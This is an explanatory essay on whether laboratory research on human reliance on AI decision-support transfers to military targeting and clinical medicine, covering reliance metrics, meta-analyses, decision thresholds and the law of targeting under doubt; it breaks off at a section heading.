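# Do laboratory findings on human-agent collaboration hold for military targeting and medicine?

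## What do laboratory tasks with an agent measure?

In human-agent collaboration, a person and a computer system work together on a task. The agent may be a robot or software, and it may advise the person or act alongside them. A radiologist who reads a scan with a program that marks suspicious areas is collaborating with an agent, and so is a military officer who chooses from a list of possible targets that software has ranked. Both programs are decision-support systems, which flag, rank or recommend while a person formally decides.

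Research on human-agent teams is extensive and scattered across psychology, engineering and computer science. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) defines such a team as people and agents who pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and coordinate as they go. Its search of research on human-computer interaction found 133 papers, published between 2007 and 2024, that studied these teams with human participants. In a typical experiment, volunteers spend a short time at a screen solving a series of small problems with an agent for modest pay, and their mistakes hurt nobody. In targeting, a mistake can kill a bystander, meaning someone harmed by a decision they had no part in making, and in medicine it can injure a patient. Whether laboratory results hold in these settings depends first on what the tasks measure.

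### Tasks in which the agent advises

A task might use a set of hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. For each review, the participant first judges whether it is genuine. The screen then shows the agent's answer, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation, such as a display of the words that most influenced the answer. The participant keeps or changes the first answer, and the computer records the final choice. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the human as the judge.

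*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people tell good advice from bad. Twenty of them used a procedure like this one, with two or more steps. Four papers, some of which reported several studies, used a concurrent version, in which the advice is on the screen from the start. That version is closer to the way many people use software at work, but it leaves no record of what the participant would have answered alone.

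Laboratory tasks are usually brief and give participants no feedback on whether their answers were correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded the design of 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session, no practice trials and a median of 30 cases. Only 10 included a condition with such feedback.

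### Tasks in which person and agent act at once

In a real-time task, the person and the agent each move a figure, and the result depends on what both do. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, built a pursuit game in which the participant steers one square through a maze, the agent steers another, and two targets run away from them. The targets get as many moves as their pursuers, so the participant cannot catch one alone and has to close in from one side while the agent closes in from the other. Neither pursuer may turn back. In some mazes the shorter passage has a side exit through which the target may escape. The agent can calculate whether it will, but a person finds this hard to judge at a glance. At each step the participant chooses where to go, with no time limit, and then all the figures move simultaneously.

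The 100 participants, recruited through a crowdsourcing site in Japan, played with three versions of the agent. One helped with whichever target the person seemed to be chasing, another showed the best target outright, and a third only hinted at it through the direction of its own moves. Nakahashi and Yamada counted how often the person and agent caught the best target, and asked participants to rate, among other things, how much they felt they had led. Both kinds of guidance raised the catch rate, by amounts that did not differ significantly, and people felt more in charge when the agent only hinted. The researchers describe the environment as small and simple, which they say made the agent's intention easier to read.

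The other common setting is a shared kitchen, adapted from the video game Overcooked. The rules in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) are representative. A player fetches three onions and puts them in a pot, the soup cooks for 20 time steps, and one of them brings a dish and carries the soup to the counter. Both players receive the same reward for each soup. If both try to enter the same square, neither moves, so a clumsy partner slows the work even when it is working toward the shared reward. In *CooT* (2025), participants moved with the arrow keys and could see the score and the remaining time throughout.

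These games are short. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 time steps, or four minutes, which it described as longer than usual. Many earlier studies stopped at 400 or 600 steps, which is a minute or less at the same speed. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people recruited online each received $11 to play six games, one with each type of agent. The median participant finished in 34 minutes. After every game, participants rated statements about the agent, for instance that it had adapted to them or had often got in their way. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar design, with four 80-second games and a workload questionnaire after each.

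A kitchen game therefore yields a joint score and the player's impressions. The agent usually makes no recommendation that the player could accept or decline, so researchers have to infer reliance from movements, such as a player waiting at the pot for the agent to bring an onion. These games are most useful for studying coordination, workload and the sense of control. The advice task is better for studying whether people follow bad advice.

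### How researchers score reliance

Reliance is what a person does with an agent's output. Trust is an attitude, the person's expectation that the agent will help when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Trust and reliance don't always match, since someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or may like a system because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis therefore argue that a high trust rating is not evidence that people use a system well.

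Appropriate reliance means following advice when that gives the better expected result and rejecting it when it does not. Over-reliance is following advice the person should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice they should have followed. Laboratory studies usually judge reliance by whether the advice was correct, which is easier to count than the expected result. In a hypothetical study, a participant judges whether each of 40 scans shows a tumour. The agent is right on 30 and wrong on 10, and "followed" means that the participant's final answer matched the agent's.

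| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Advice wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The over-reliance rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%. The participant ends with 28 correct answers (24 plus 4), an accuracy of 70%. The participant agrees with the agent on 75% of cases, which equals the agent's accuracy, but this does not show that reliance was well matched, because some of the agreement was on cases the agent got wrong.

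A participant who always followed the agent would score 100% on over-reliance but still get 75% of the scans right, more than our invented participant did. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad may therefore do best by always following a fairly accurate agent, despite the high over-reliance score. The table also counts all errors equally, but a flag that is probably false may still be worth following if missing a tumour does far more harm than a needless test.

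Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking, is one explanation for the wrong answers in the lower left cell. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong cue, for example by calling back a healthy patient because the agent marked a shadow. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the agent gave no cue, for example by overlooking a tumour that it did not mark. If four of the six wrong answers in that cell followed false marks and two followed missing ones, the participant made four errors of commission and two of omission. The count cannot establish that automation bias caused them, because a person may check carefully and still reach the same wrong answer as the agent.

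Algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting advice because it comes from an algorithm, belongs in the upper right cell, with a similar reservation. Our participant might have turned down the six correct recommendations out of aversion, or out of confidence in their own judgment. To separate the two, an experimenter has to give the same advice to other participants and attribute it to a human expert.

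The first answer in the two-step procedure, given before the participant sees any advice, helps with part of this. Suppose the participant's first answers were right on 18 of the 30 scans where the agent was right and on 8 of the 10 where it was wrong, or 26 of 40 (65%) overall. Then in 18 of the 24 cases counted as correct following, the participant already had the right answer and the agent changed nothing. In two of the six cases of over-reliance, the participant had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

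Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that exclude these overlaps. Relative AI reliance covers only cases where the person began wrong and the agent was right. The participant switched in 6 of 12 such cases, or 50%. Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person began right and the agent was wrong. The participant held firm in 4 of 8, also 50%. By these measures, the participant did no better than chance when the choice mattered. Of the 22 papers in the review, ten took this approach, ten used the simpler one, and two used a third that measures whether the agent's influence did good or harm. Thirteen papers reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. A result from one paper may therefore have no counterpart in another, even when both are presented as measuring appropriate reliance.

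### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the field's reference point, is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with AI systems older than today's chatbots. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two combined. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

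People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), a result called human augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy. Our invented participant shows the same pattern, scoring 65% alone and 70% with advice, while the agent scores 75% by itself. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which made up about 85% of the comparisons. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when the human was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

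Where law or ethics rules out full automation in targeting or medicine, the practical alternative to a person with an agent is a person without one. Vaccaro and colleagues regard augmentation as a suitable measure in such high-stakes settings. They found that people with an agent did better on average than people without one, but also saw signs that journals had published favourable results more readily. Nearly all the variation between comparisons reflected real differences among the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or headquarters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

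Newer systems have not removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53. Against the better of the human or the AI alone, the figure was −0.35, but it is based on only 171 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

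In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, gained less from AI than other participants did. Neither finding isolates the effect of expertise, because studies with doctors use different tasks from studies with crowdworkers. According to the update, when features overlap like this, an effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, reviewed 44 articles, limited to controlled experiments with experts. They concluded that the pair can outperform both of its members only if human and system perform at similar and high levels, a condition that many pairs will not meet.

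Haag (2026) pooled experiments in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* and found only a small gain from adding an explanation to the AI's advice. Reported gains were larger in the studies with a higher risk of bias. The analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests one possible reason for the small gain, which is that people may need to see how cases turn out before an explanation helps them. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the difference may have some other cause.

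### How far the laboratory is from targeting and medicine

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the experiment that produced it. It has four dimensions. The *people* may differ, as when students stand in for surgeons. The *treatments* may differ, which here means the agent, how often it errs and how it presents its advice. The *outcomes* may differ, as when an experiment measures accuracy on a test set rather than patient survival. The *settings* may differ, including the task, the organisation around it and the consequences of a mistake.

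The evidence on the first two dimensions is thin. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or crowdworkers. Samples were large, averaging about 309 people, but in 45% of the papers the task was unrelated to what the participants knew. Half the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven used a simulated agent with no working AI model. Simulation lets experimenters control when the agent errs, which is valuable for measuring over-reliance, but the errors may occur where a real system would not make them and may be easier or harder to notice. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), another review of this literature, criticizes research on reliance more broadly for largely overlooking realistic decision-making.

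The table compares the typical laboratory task with decisions in military targeting and medicine. Its last two columns are outlines, because procedures differ among armed forces and among hospitals, and an emergency can remove the usual checks. The base rate is the share of cases that contain what people are looking for, such as a tumour or an enemy.

| | Typical laboratory task | Targeting decision | Clinical decision |
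|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Lay volunteers, often recruited online | Trained officers and analysts | Qualified clinicians |
| Length | One session of some 30 cases, or a few short games | Minutes to weeks for one target, within a longer campaign | Minutes to days for one patient, within a career of similar cases |
| Base rate | Chosen by the experimenter | Uncertain, and shifts with place and time | Varies by clinic; very low in cancer screening |
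| Feedback | Usually none in advice tasks; a running score in games | Late and partial; damage may be visible when the identity of the dead is not | Late and uneven; a biopsy can settle a flagged case, while a missed one may surface years later |
| Who bears the harm | No one | Bystanders, the people targeted, friendly troops | The patient |
| Who answers for it | No one, beyond a lost bonus | The commander and the state, under military law and the law of war | The clinician and the hospital, under professional rules and civil law |
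| Who else checks | No one | Often other analysts, a legal adviser and higher command | Often a second reader, colleagues or later tests |

Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that many experiments measure performance only by overall accuracy, although in fields such as radiology a rare error can be extremely harmful. A person who adds nothing to average accuracy might still be useful if they catch the few most damaging mistakes. An experiment that gives 30 easy cases equal weight is unlikely to detect this benefit.

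A difference between the laboratory and the field affects whether a finding transfers only if it is an effect modifier, a feature of the people or the setting that changes the size or direction of the effect. Researchers can sometimes predict the change if they have measured that feature. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which only the material changed, while the interface, the pool of participants and the agent's accuracy (73%) stayed the same. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the agent, which was worse than the agent alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the agent, which was better than either alone.

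## When is it right to follow an agent if errors harm others?

People had more reason to follow the agent on hotel reviews than on photographs of birds, because their own judgment of reviews was poorer. The base rate and the harm done by each kind of mistake can also change how far someone should rely on an agent, even if its accuracy stays the same. Since the 1970s, doctors have had a simple calculation that combines these two factors to help them decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The same calculation can be applied to striking a target, although lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether it should decide the matter.

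### The threshold for acting

A case is positive if the tumour or the enemy is really there, and p is the probability of that. The person can either act, by recalling a patient for tests or ordering a strike, or hold back. Acting on a negative case is a false alarm, and holding back on a positive case is a miss. C_FP is how much worse the outcome of a false alarm is than the outcome of the right decision would have been in the same case, and C_FN is the same measure for a miss.

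Someone who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of holding back is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the person should act only if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how harmful the two errors are relative to each other. If they are equally harmful, it is 0.50. Djulbegovic (2014) gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic before knowing what is wrong. If the drug helps an infected patient nine times as much as it harms an uninfected one, the doctor should prescribe it whenever the probability of infection is above 10%.

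### What the agent's advice adds

To use the rule, the person needs the probability after seeing the advice. Suppose the agent has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of positive cases, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of negative ones. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the base rate:

p after a flag = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

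Suppose 1,000 people are seen near a front line, half of them enemy fighters and half civilians. The agent flags 450 of the fighters and 50 of the civilians, so the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is 450/500, or 0.90. If a wrongful strike and a missed one are equally bad, that probability only has to exceed 0.50, and the officer should follow the flag. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad, the probability has to exceed 10/11, or about 0.909, and the flag alone is not enough.

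The same agent could be used in a cancer screening programme in which 2% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have cancer and the agent flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so a flagged patient has cancer with probability 18/116, or 0.155. If the programme considers a missed cancer as bad as twenty needless recalls, its threshold for recall is 1/21, or 0.048, so it should recall everyone the agent flags. A patient the agent clears has a 0.002 probability of cancer, so the programme does not need to recall that patient.

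| Setting | Base rate | False alarm : miss | Probability after flag | Threshold | Follow the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, equal costs | 50% | 1 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Strike, wrongful strike far worse | 50% | 10 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.909 | Not on its own |
| Screening, missed cancer far worse | 2% | 1 : 20 | 0.155 | 0.048 | Yes |

The cost ratios and steady accuracy in our example are illustrative. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite a press report on Maven, a US military system that finds objects in imagery. Human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Maven, or 30% on a cloudy or snowy day. Those figures describe the system as it was by 2024 and don't include how often it reported tanks that were not there. If the sensitivity of the agent in our example fell to 30% and its specificity stayed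 at 90%, a flag would raise the probability from 0.50 to only 0.75.

### Why accuracy scores hide this

An accuracy score gives every error the same weight, so the worse policy can score higher. The next table covers 1,000 cases in each of the last two settings above. For strikes, the weighted cost counts a missed strike as 1 and a wrongful strike as 10; for screening, it counts a needless recall as 1 and a missed cancer as 20.

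| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike everyone flagged | 50 | 50 | 90% | 550 |
| Strike no one | 0 | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| Recall everyone flagged | 98 | 2 | 90% | 138 |
| Recall no one | 0 | 20 | 98% | 400 |

By accuracy, the officer should follow the agent and the screening programme should switch it off. By weighted cost, both conclusions reverse.

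The over-reliance rate has the same weakness. A clinic that recalls every flagged patient and nobody else would have a rate of 100%, although it made the better choice in every case given what it knew at the time.

### When a human check adds something

An officer who finds the flag insufficient can ask a colleague to look. Suppose the colleague confirms 75% of real fighters and, by mistake, 15% of civilians. A confirmation is then five times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian, a likelihood ratio of 5. After the flag, the odds are 9 to 1 that the person is a fighter. The confirmation multiplies those odds by 5, which gives 45 to 1, or a probability of 0.978. This is above the threshold of 0.909.

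This works only if the colleague's errors are independent of the agent's. In particular, the colleague must be no more likely to mistake a civilian for a target when the agent has made the same mistake. A colleague who echoes the agent confirms every flag, right or wrong, so the second approval adds no evidence. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.90.

Most checks probably fall between these extremes. In our example, a little independence is enough because the odds only have to rise from 9 to 1 to just over 10 to 1. If a wrongful strike counted a hundred times as much as a missed one, the threshold would be 0.990, and even the fully independent check would not be enough.

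Two people checking a decision can also make the same error without deferring to each other, if both rely on the same faulty source. On 28 February 2026 an American missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) puts the reported deaths at more than 150 civilians, most of them children, and calls for a war crimes investigation. A Homeland Security News Wire commentary, *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*, cites *New York Times* reporting which suggests that outdated intelligence led to the school's misidentification as a target. The school stood next to a military installation, but maps labelled it clearly and its sports field was visible in satellite images. The commentary does not blame an AI system for the error. A second officer who relied on the same outdated intelligence would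 have confirmed the target, so an independent check requires a separate source, such as a current map, that might reveal the error.

Time pressure makes echoing more likely. Nadibaidze and colleagues collected press accounts of how soldiers handle an agent's recommendations. A senior American targeting expert said that with Maven he could sign off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He described the process as "Accept. Accept. Accept". Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that software proposed in Gaza. These are individual accounts from which we can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and other analysts may have examined a target before it reached the person who approved it. But someone with 20 seconds has little chance to consult anything beyond what the agent displays.

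A further check is not always worth having. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the treatment rule to cover this by using two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is useful only between the two, where its result could change the decision. Suppose a second reader as skilled as the officer's colleague sees no cancer on a flagged scan. The probability of cancer drops from 0.155 to 0.051, which is still above the programme's threshold of 0.048. The patient needs a recall either way, so the programme gains nothing from the second reading. But if the officer's colleague disagrees with a flag, the probability falls to 0.73 and the case for a strike is much weaker.

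### Who sets the costs

So far we have taken as given how bad each kind of error is. In practice someone has to decide this, and that person is often not the one who gets hurt.

In medicine, the patient can have a say. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues worked out how the values of clinicians and patients determine the risk at which a treatment becomes worthwhile. Their calculation uses the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes. A patient who would accept it if up to 50 people had to take it to prevent one stroke should take it if their risk of stroke is above 8% (1 ÷ (50 × 0.25)). Another patient, who minds the side effects more and sets the limit at 25 people, should take it only if their risk is above 16%. The two patients may be right to decide differently even if they have the same scan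 and the same advice from the same agent.

Informed consent, a patient's agreement after hearing the likely benefits and harms, lets the decision reflect this variation. A doctor can tell a patient flagged by the agent that about 84% of such patients turn out to be healthy, and the patient can decline further tests. Besides protecting the doctor, consent therefore lets the person who will bear the harm use their own cost ratio instead of the programme's.

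Consent does not cover every case, though. A screening programme chooses its threshold before it invites anyone, so a patient just below it never learns that there was a choice. Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient. Some harms also fall on third parties, such as when needless antibiotics breed resistant bacteria that infect people who never agreed to the risk.

A bystander in a war has no comparable say. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that the number of civilian deaths an armed force will accept depends on its targeting doctrine and its rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may use force. They cite reports that after the attacks of October 2023, Israel widened its category of human targets from senior commanders to all suspected Hamas operatives and accepted more civilian deaths per strike. They attribute the effects on civilians to such choices combined with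 the software's technical features. In our example, a change of doctrine can lower the threshold overnight without any change to the agent.

The US military has recently had its own dispute about how much weight to give civilians. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders in early 2025 about cutting a programme that placed civilian-protection staff in regional commands. None of them chose to abolish it. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth cut the programme to a handful of people, although the Pentagon may now partly restore it. The warning concerned the probability of errors as well as the harm they do. Staff who know where civilians live and move help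 officers estimate who is a fighter, and an officer needs that estimate however little weight he gives to a mistake.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

The law of armed conflict restricts the weighing of harms against benefits more than medicine does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out the main rules in its casebook. Attackers may aim only at combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Even if the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality requires them to weigh the expected incidental harm to civilians against the military advantage, and forbids the attack if that harm would be excessive. Our example concerns the earlier question of whether the flagged person is a lawful target.

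Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The protocol is a 1977 treaty that binds 174 states but not the United States.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a literal reading of the rule, which would forbid a strike even at 0.978 because some doubt remains. They note that the states that drafted the treaty never settled how much doubt is too much, and that armed forces have always attacked some targets despite uncertainty. Under Britain's military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. US policy in 2013 required "near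 certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a stricter standard than the law's.

Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, propose that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. In their inequality, the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it must exceed the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the strike kills, and how closely the death is linked to the effect. The probability of unintended harm depends on whether the attacker has the wrong person and whether the strike kills.

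If the target is a person, the chance that the strike kills is usually the same on both sides, so it cancels out. If the death is also certain to have the desired effect, this is what remains:

p × value of the effect > (1 − p) × value of the harm

This formula is the same threshold rule, weighing the effect lost by a missed strike against the civilian life lost in a wrongful one. The extra term matters when the strike is only weakly linked to the desired effect. If an armed group can quickly replace a dead commander, and killing him therefore achieves only half the desired effect, the threshold in our example rises from 0.909 to 0.952. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can put exact numbers on these values, and they call their ideas tentative.

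American doctrine has moved partly towards the treaty. Before 2023, the Defense Department denied in its Law of War Manual that there was any legal presumption of civilian status. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, on the military law blog Articles of War, quote one of its reasons, that a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The department also warned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, according to another post on the blog. It reversed its position in the 2023 revision, and commanders must now presume that a person is a civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), also on Articles of War, Schmitt welcomed the change and stressed that commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

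The revised manual therefore allows some trade-offs. It lists the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage among the circumstances that bear on a reasonable decision. These are roughly the terms of the threshold rule. But it also forbids attacks based on "mere speculation", however valuable the target. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, argued in another Articles of War post that the limit is too vague. He wrote that a presumption is worth only as much as the information needed to overturn it, and that the manual's main test is good faith. The manual leaves it unclear whether a commander has broken the law if he honestly believed something that no reasonable commander would have believed on the same facts.

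The duty to take precautions also goes beyond the threshold calculation. In the medical model, a test is worth doing only if it could change the decision and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An attacker must do what is feasible to verify a target, even if already fairly sure. Feasibility depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own forces and the military advantage lost by waiting, so the drawbacks of checking still matter. But an officer who had a probability of 0.978 and live drone footage of the target, and could safely wait ten minutes, would struggle to justify attacking without having anyone watch the footage.

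### Weighing harm to bystanders

Those who favour weighing expected costs can point out that holding back may kill people too. A fighter whom the officer spares may go on to attack a village, and the villagers are as much bystanders as a civilian whom the agent flagged by mistake. A fixed standard of certainty also involves a trade-off between these harms. Requiring a probability of 0.95 before striking treats one wrongful strike as equal to 19 missed ones, and requiring 0.99 treats it as equal to 99. An army that refuses to state a ratio still applies one in its decisions, and may change it from week to week without noticing. If killing an innocent person is much worse than failing to prevent a death, those who weigh costs can increase C_FP, the cost assigned to a wrongful strike.

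But C_FN can also grow. If a commander decides that missing a certain target would be ten times worse than killing a civilian, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 0.091, and the calculation would justify a strike on someone who is very probably a civilian. Assigning a higher finite cost to a wrongful strike doesn't rule this out, because a large enough C_FN can always offset it. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) would rule it out by forbidding soldiers to intentionally kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the target might be worth. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with the costs of error, but Haque gives extra weight to the moral difference between killing and letting die.

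Schmitt and Schauss illustrate Haque's view with a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before attacking. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, reasonable confidence is enough. If they seem about to attack a much larger number, the soldier needs only a reasonable belief. Haque also requires soldiers to accept any risk to themselves that is necessary to reach the required certainty. An officer who weighs the risk to soldiers might refuse to send a patrol for a closer look because it could be ambushed. On Haque's view, the officer must send the patrol or call off the strike if there is no other way to reach that certainty.

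A floor also offers some protection against bad estimates. The attacker estimates both the base rate and how bad each error would be, often under pressure to strike. If 20% of the people near the front line were fighters, rather than 50%, the agent's flag would give a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.90, and the screen would not show the difference. In later work, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise, Haque adds that the evidence must be weighty enough to justify forming a belief at all. This matters for agents because Bayes' rule does not distinguish between kinds of evidence. If nine in ten men in a compound are fighters, the calculation gives 0.90 for a man about whom the officer knows nothing else, the same as for the person the agent flagged. Haque's condition gives a reason to treat the two differently, because nobody has observed anything about the man in the compound himself.

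*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, accepts a floor but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not a combatant. It also argues that, above that floor, giving extra weight to killing over letting die counts the same consideration twice, and that the difference between killing and letting die matters little when soldiers have special duties to protect one another. With a floor just above 0.50, our agent's flag would pass, and whether the officer may strike would again depend on how much harm each possible error would do.

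If a flagged person threatens nobody, the flag is not enough under either Haque's rule or a ratio of ten to one, and the officer needs better evidence. The two approaches give different answers when the suspected target is so valuable that the calculated threshold drops below Haque's minimum. An officer who uses the calculated threshold could then strike on a weak flag, while one who follows Haque would have to keep looking or let the target go.

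## Do the results hold for military personnel choosing targets?

Both the threshold calculation and Haque's rule assume that an officer gives an agent's flag the weight it deserves. Laboratory volunteers often fail to do this, but they are rarely officers and rarely decide whether someone dies. A few researchers have tried to make their experiments more like military targeting. These range from students recalling symbols on a screen to Israeli soldiers using a copy of a real targeting system. Volunteers in the least realistic of these gave way to the agent most of the time. Military participants gave way much less, and the Israelis approved strikes more readily on advice from a human analyst than on advice from the system. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, advice and measures, so military training may not explain the difference.

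### Civilians with a robot adviser

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked civilians to act as drone operators. The drone visited 12 sites, some occupied by enemies and others by civilians. At each site, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which mark it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

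To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also cost civilian lives. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but it could not process the images at all. The researchers had programmed it to disagree with the participant at half the sites, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not find out during the task whether any answer was correct.

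| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

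The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a projected robot as often as to a life-sized one in the room, and people changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box.

The accuracy drops of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to the sites where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time, so accuracy over a whole session fell by roughly half as much.

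Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. Judged by results, the participants did rely on the robot too much. A student who was right 72% of the time and gave way at every disagreement would have been right at only 28% of the sites where they disagreed. But the participants did not know that the advice was random, and many had a reason to give way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that they remembered the mark correctly, and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, either the person is right and the robot wrong (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) or the robot is right and the person wrong (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). The robot is then nearly three times as likely to be right, so the person should switch.

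Participants in the second experiment did hold such beliefs. On a five-point scale of ability at the task, they rated the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85, and those who saw a larger gap deferred to it more often. They had little chance to discover their mistake, because the robot disagreed with them at six sites out of 12, and two independent observers who were each right 72% of the time would disagree at about five. "Overtrust" is a fair word for crediting a machine with an ability it had never demonstrated, but it would be misleading if it suggested that people had ignored evidence against the robot, because they saw hardly any. An officer who had seen a system's test results, or had learned which of its past targets were wrong, would have evidence of its accuracy that these participants lacked.

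In both experiments, participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may therefore be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. The result is encouraging because an officer who considers a wrongful strike worse than a missed one should show the same tendency, but the participants knew that nobody would die. The researchers say that their task, which they built to create a sense of grave stakes, does not resemble the way armed forces identify threats. They call for studies with trained personnel and more realistic decisions.

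### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

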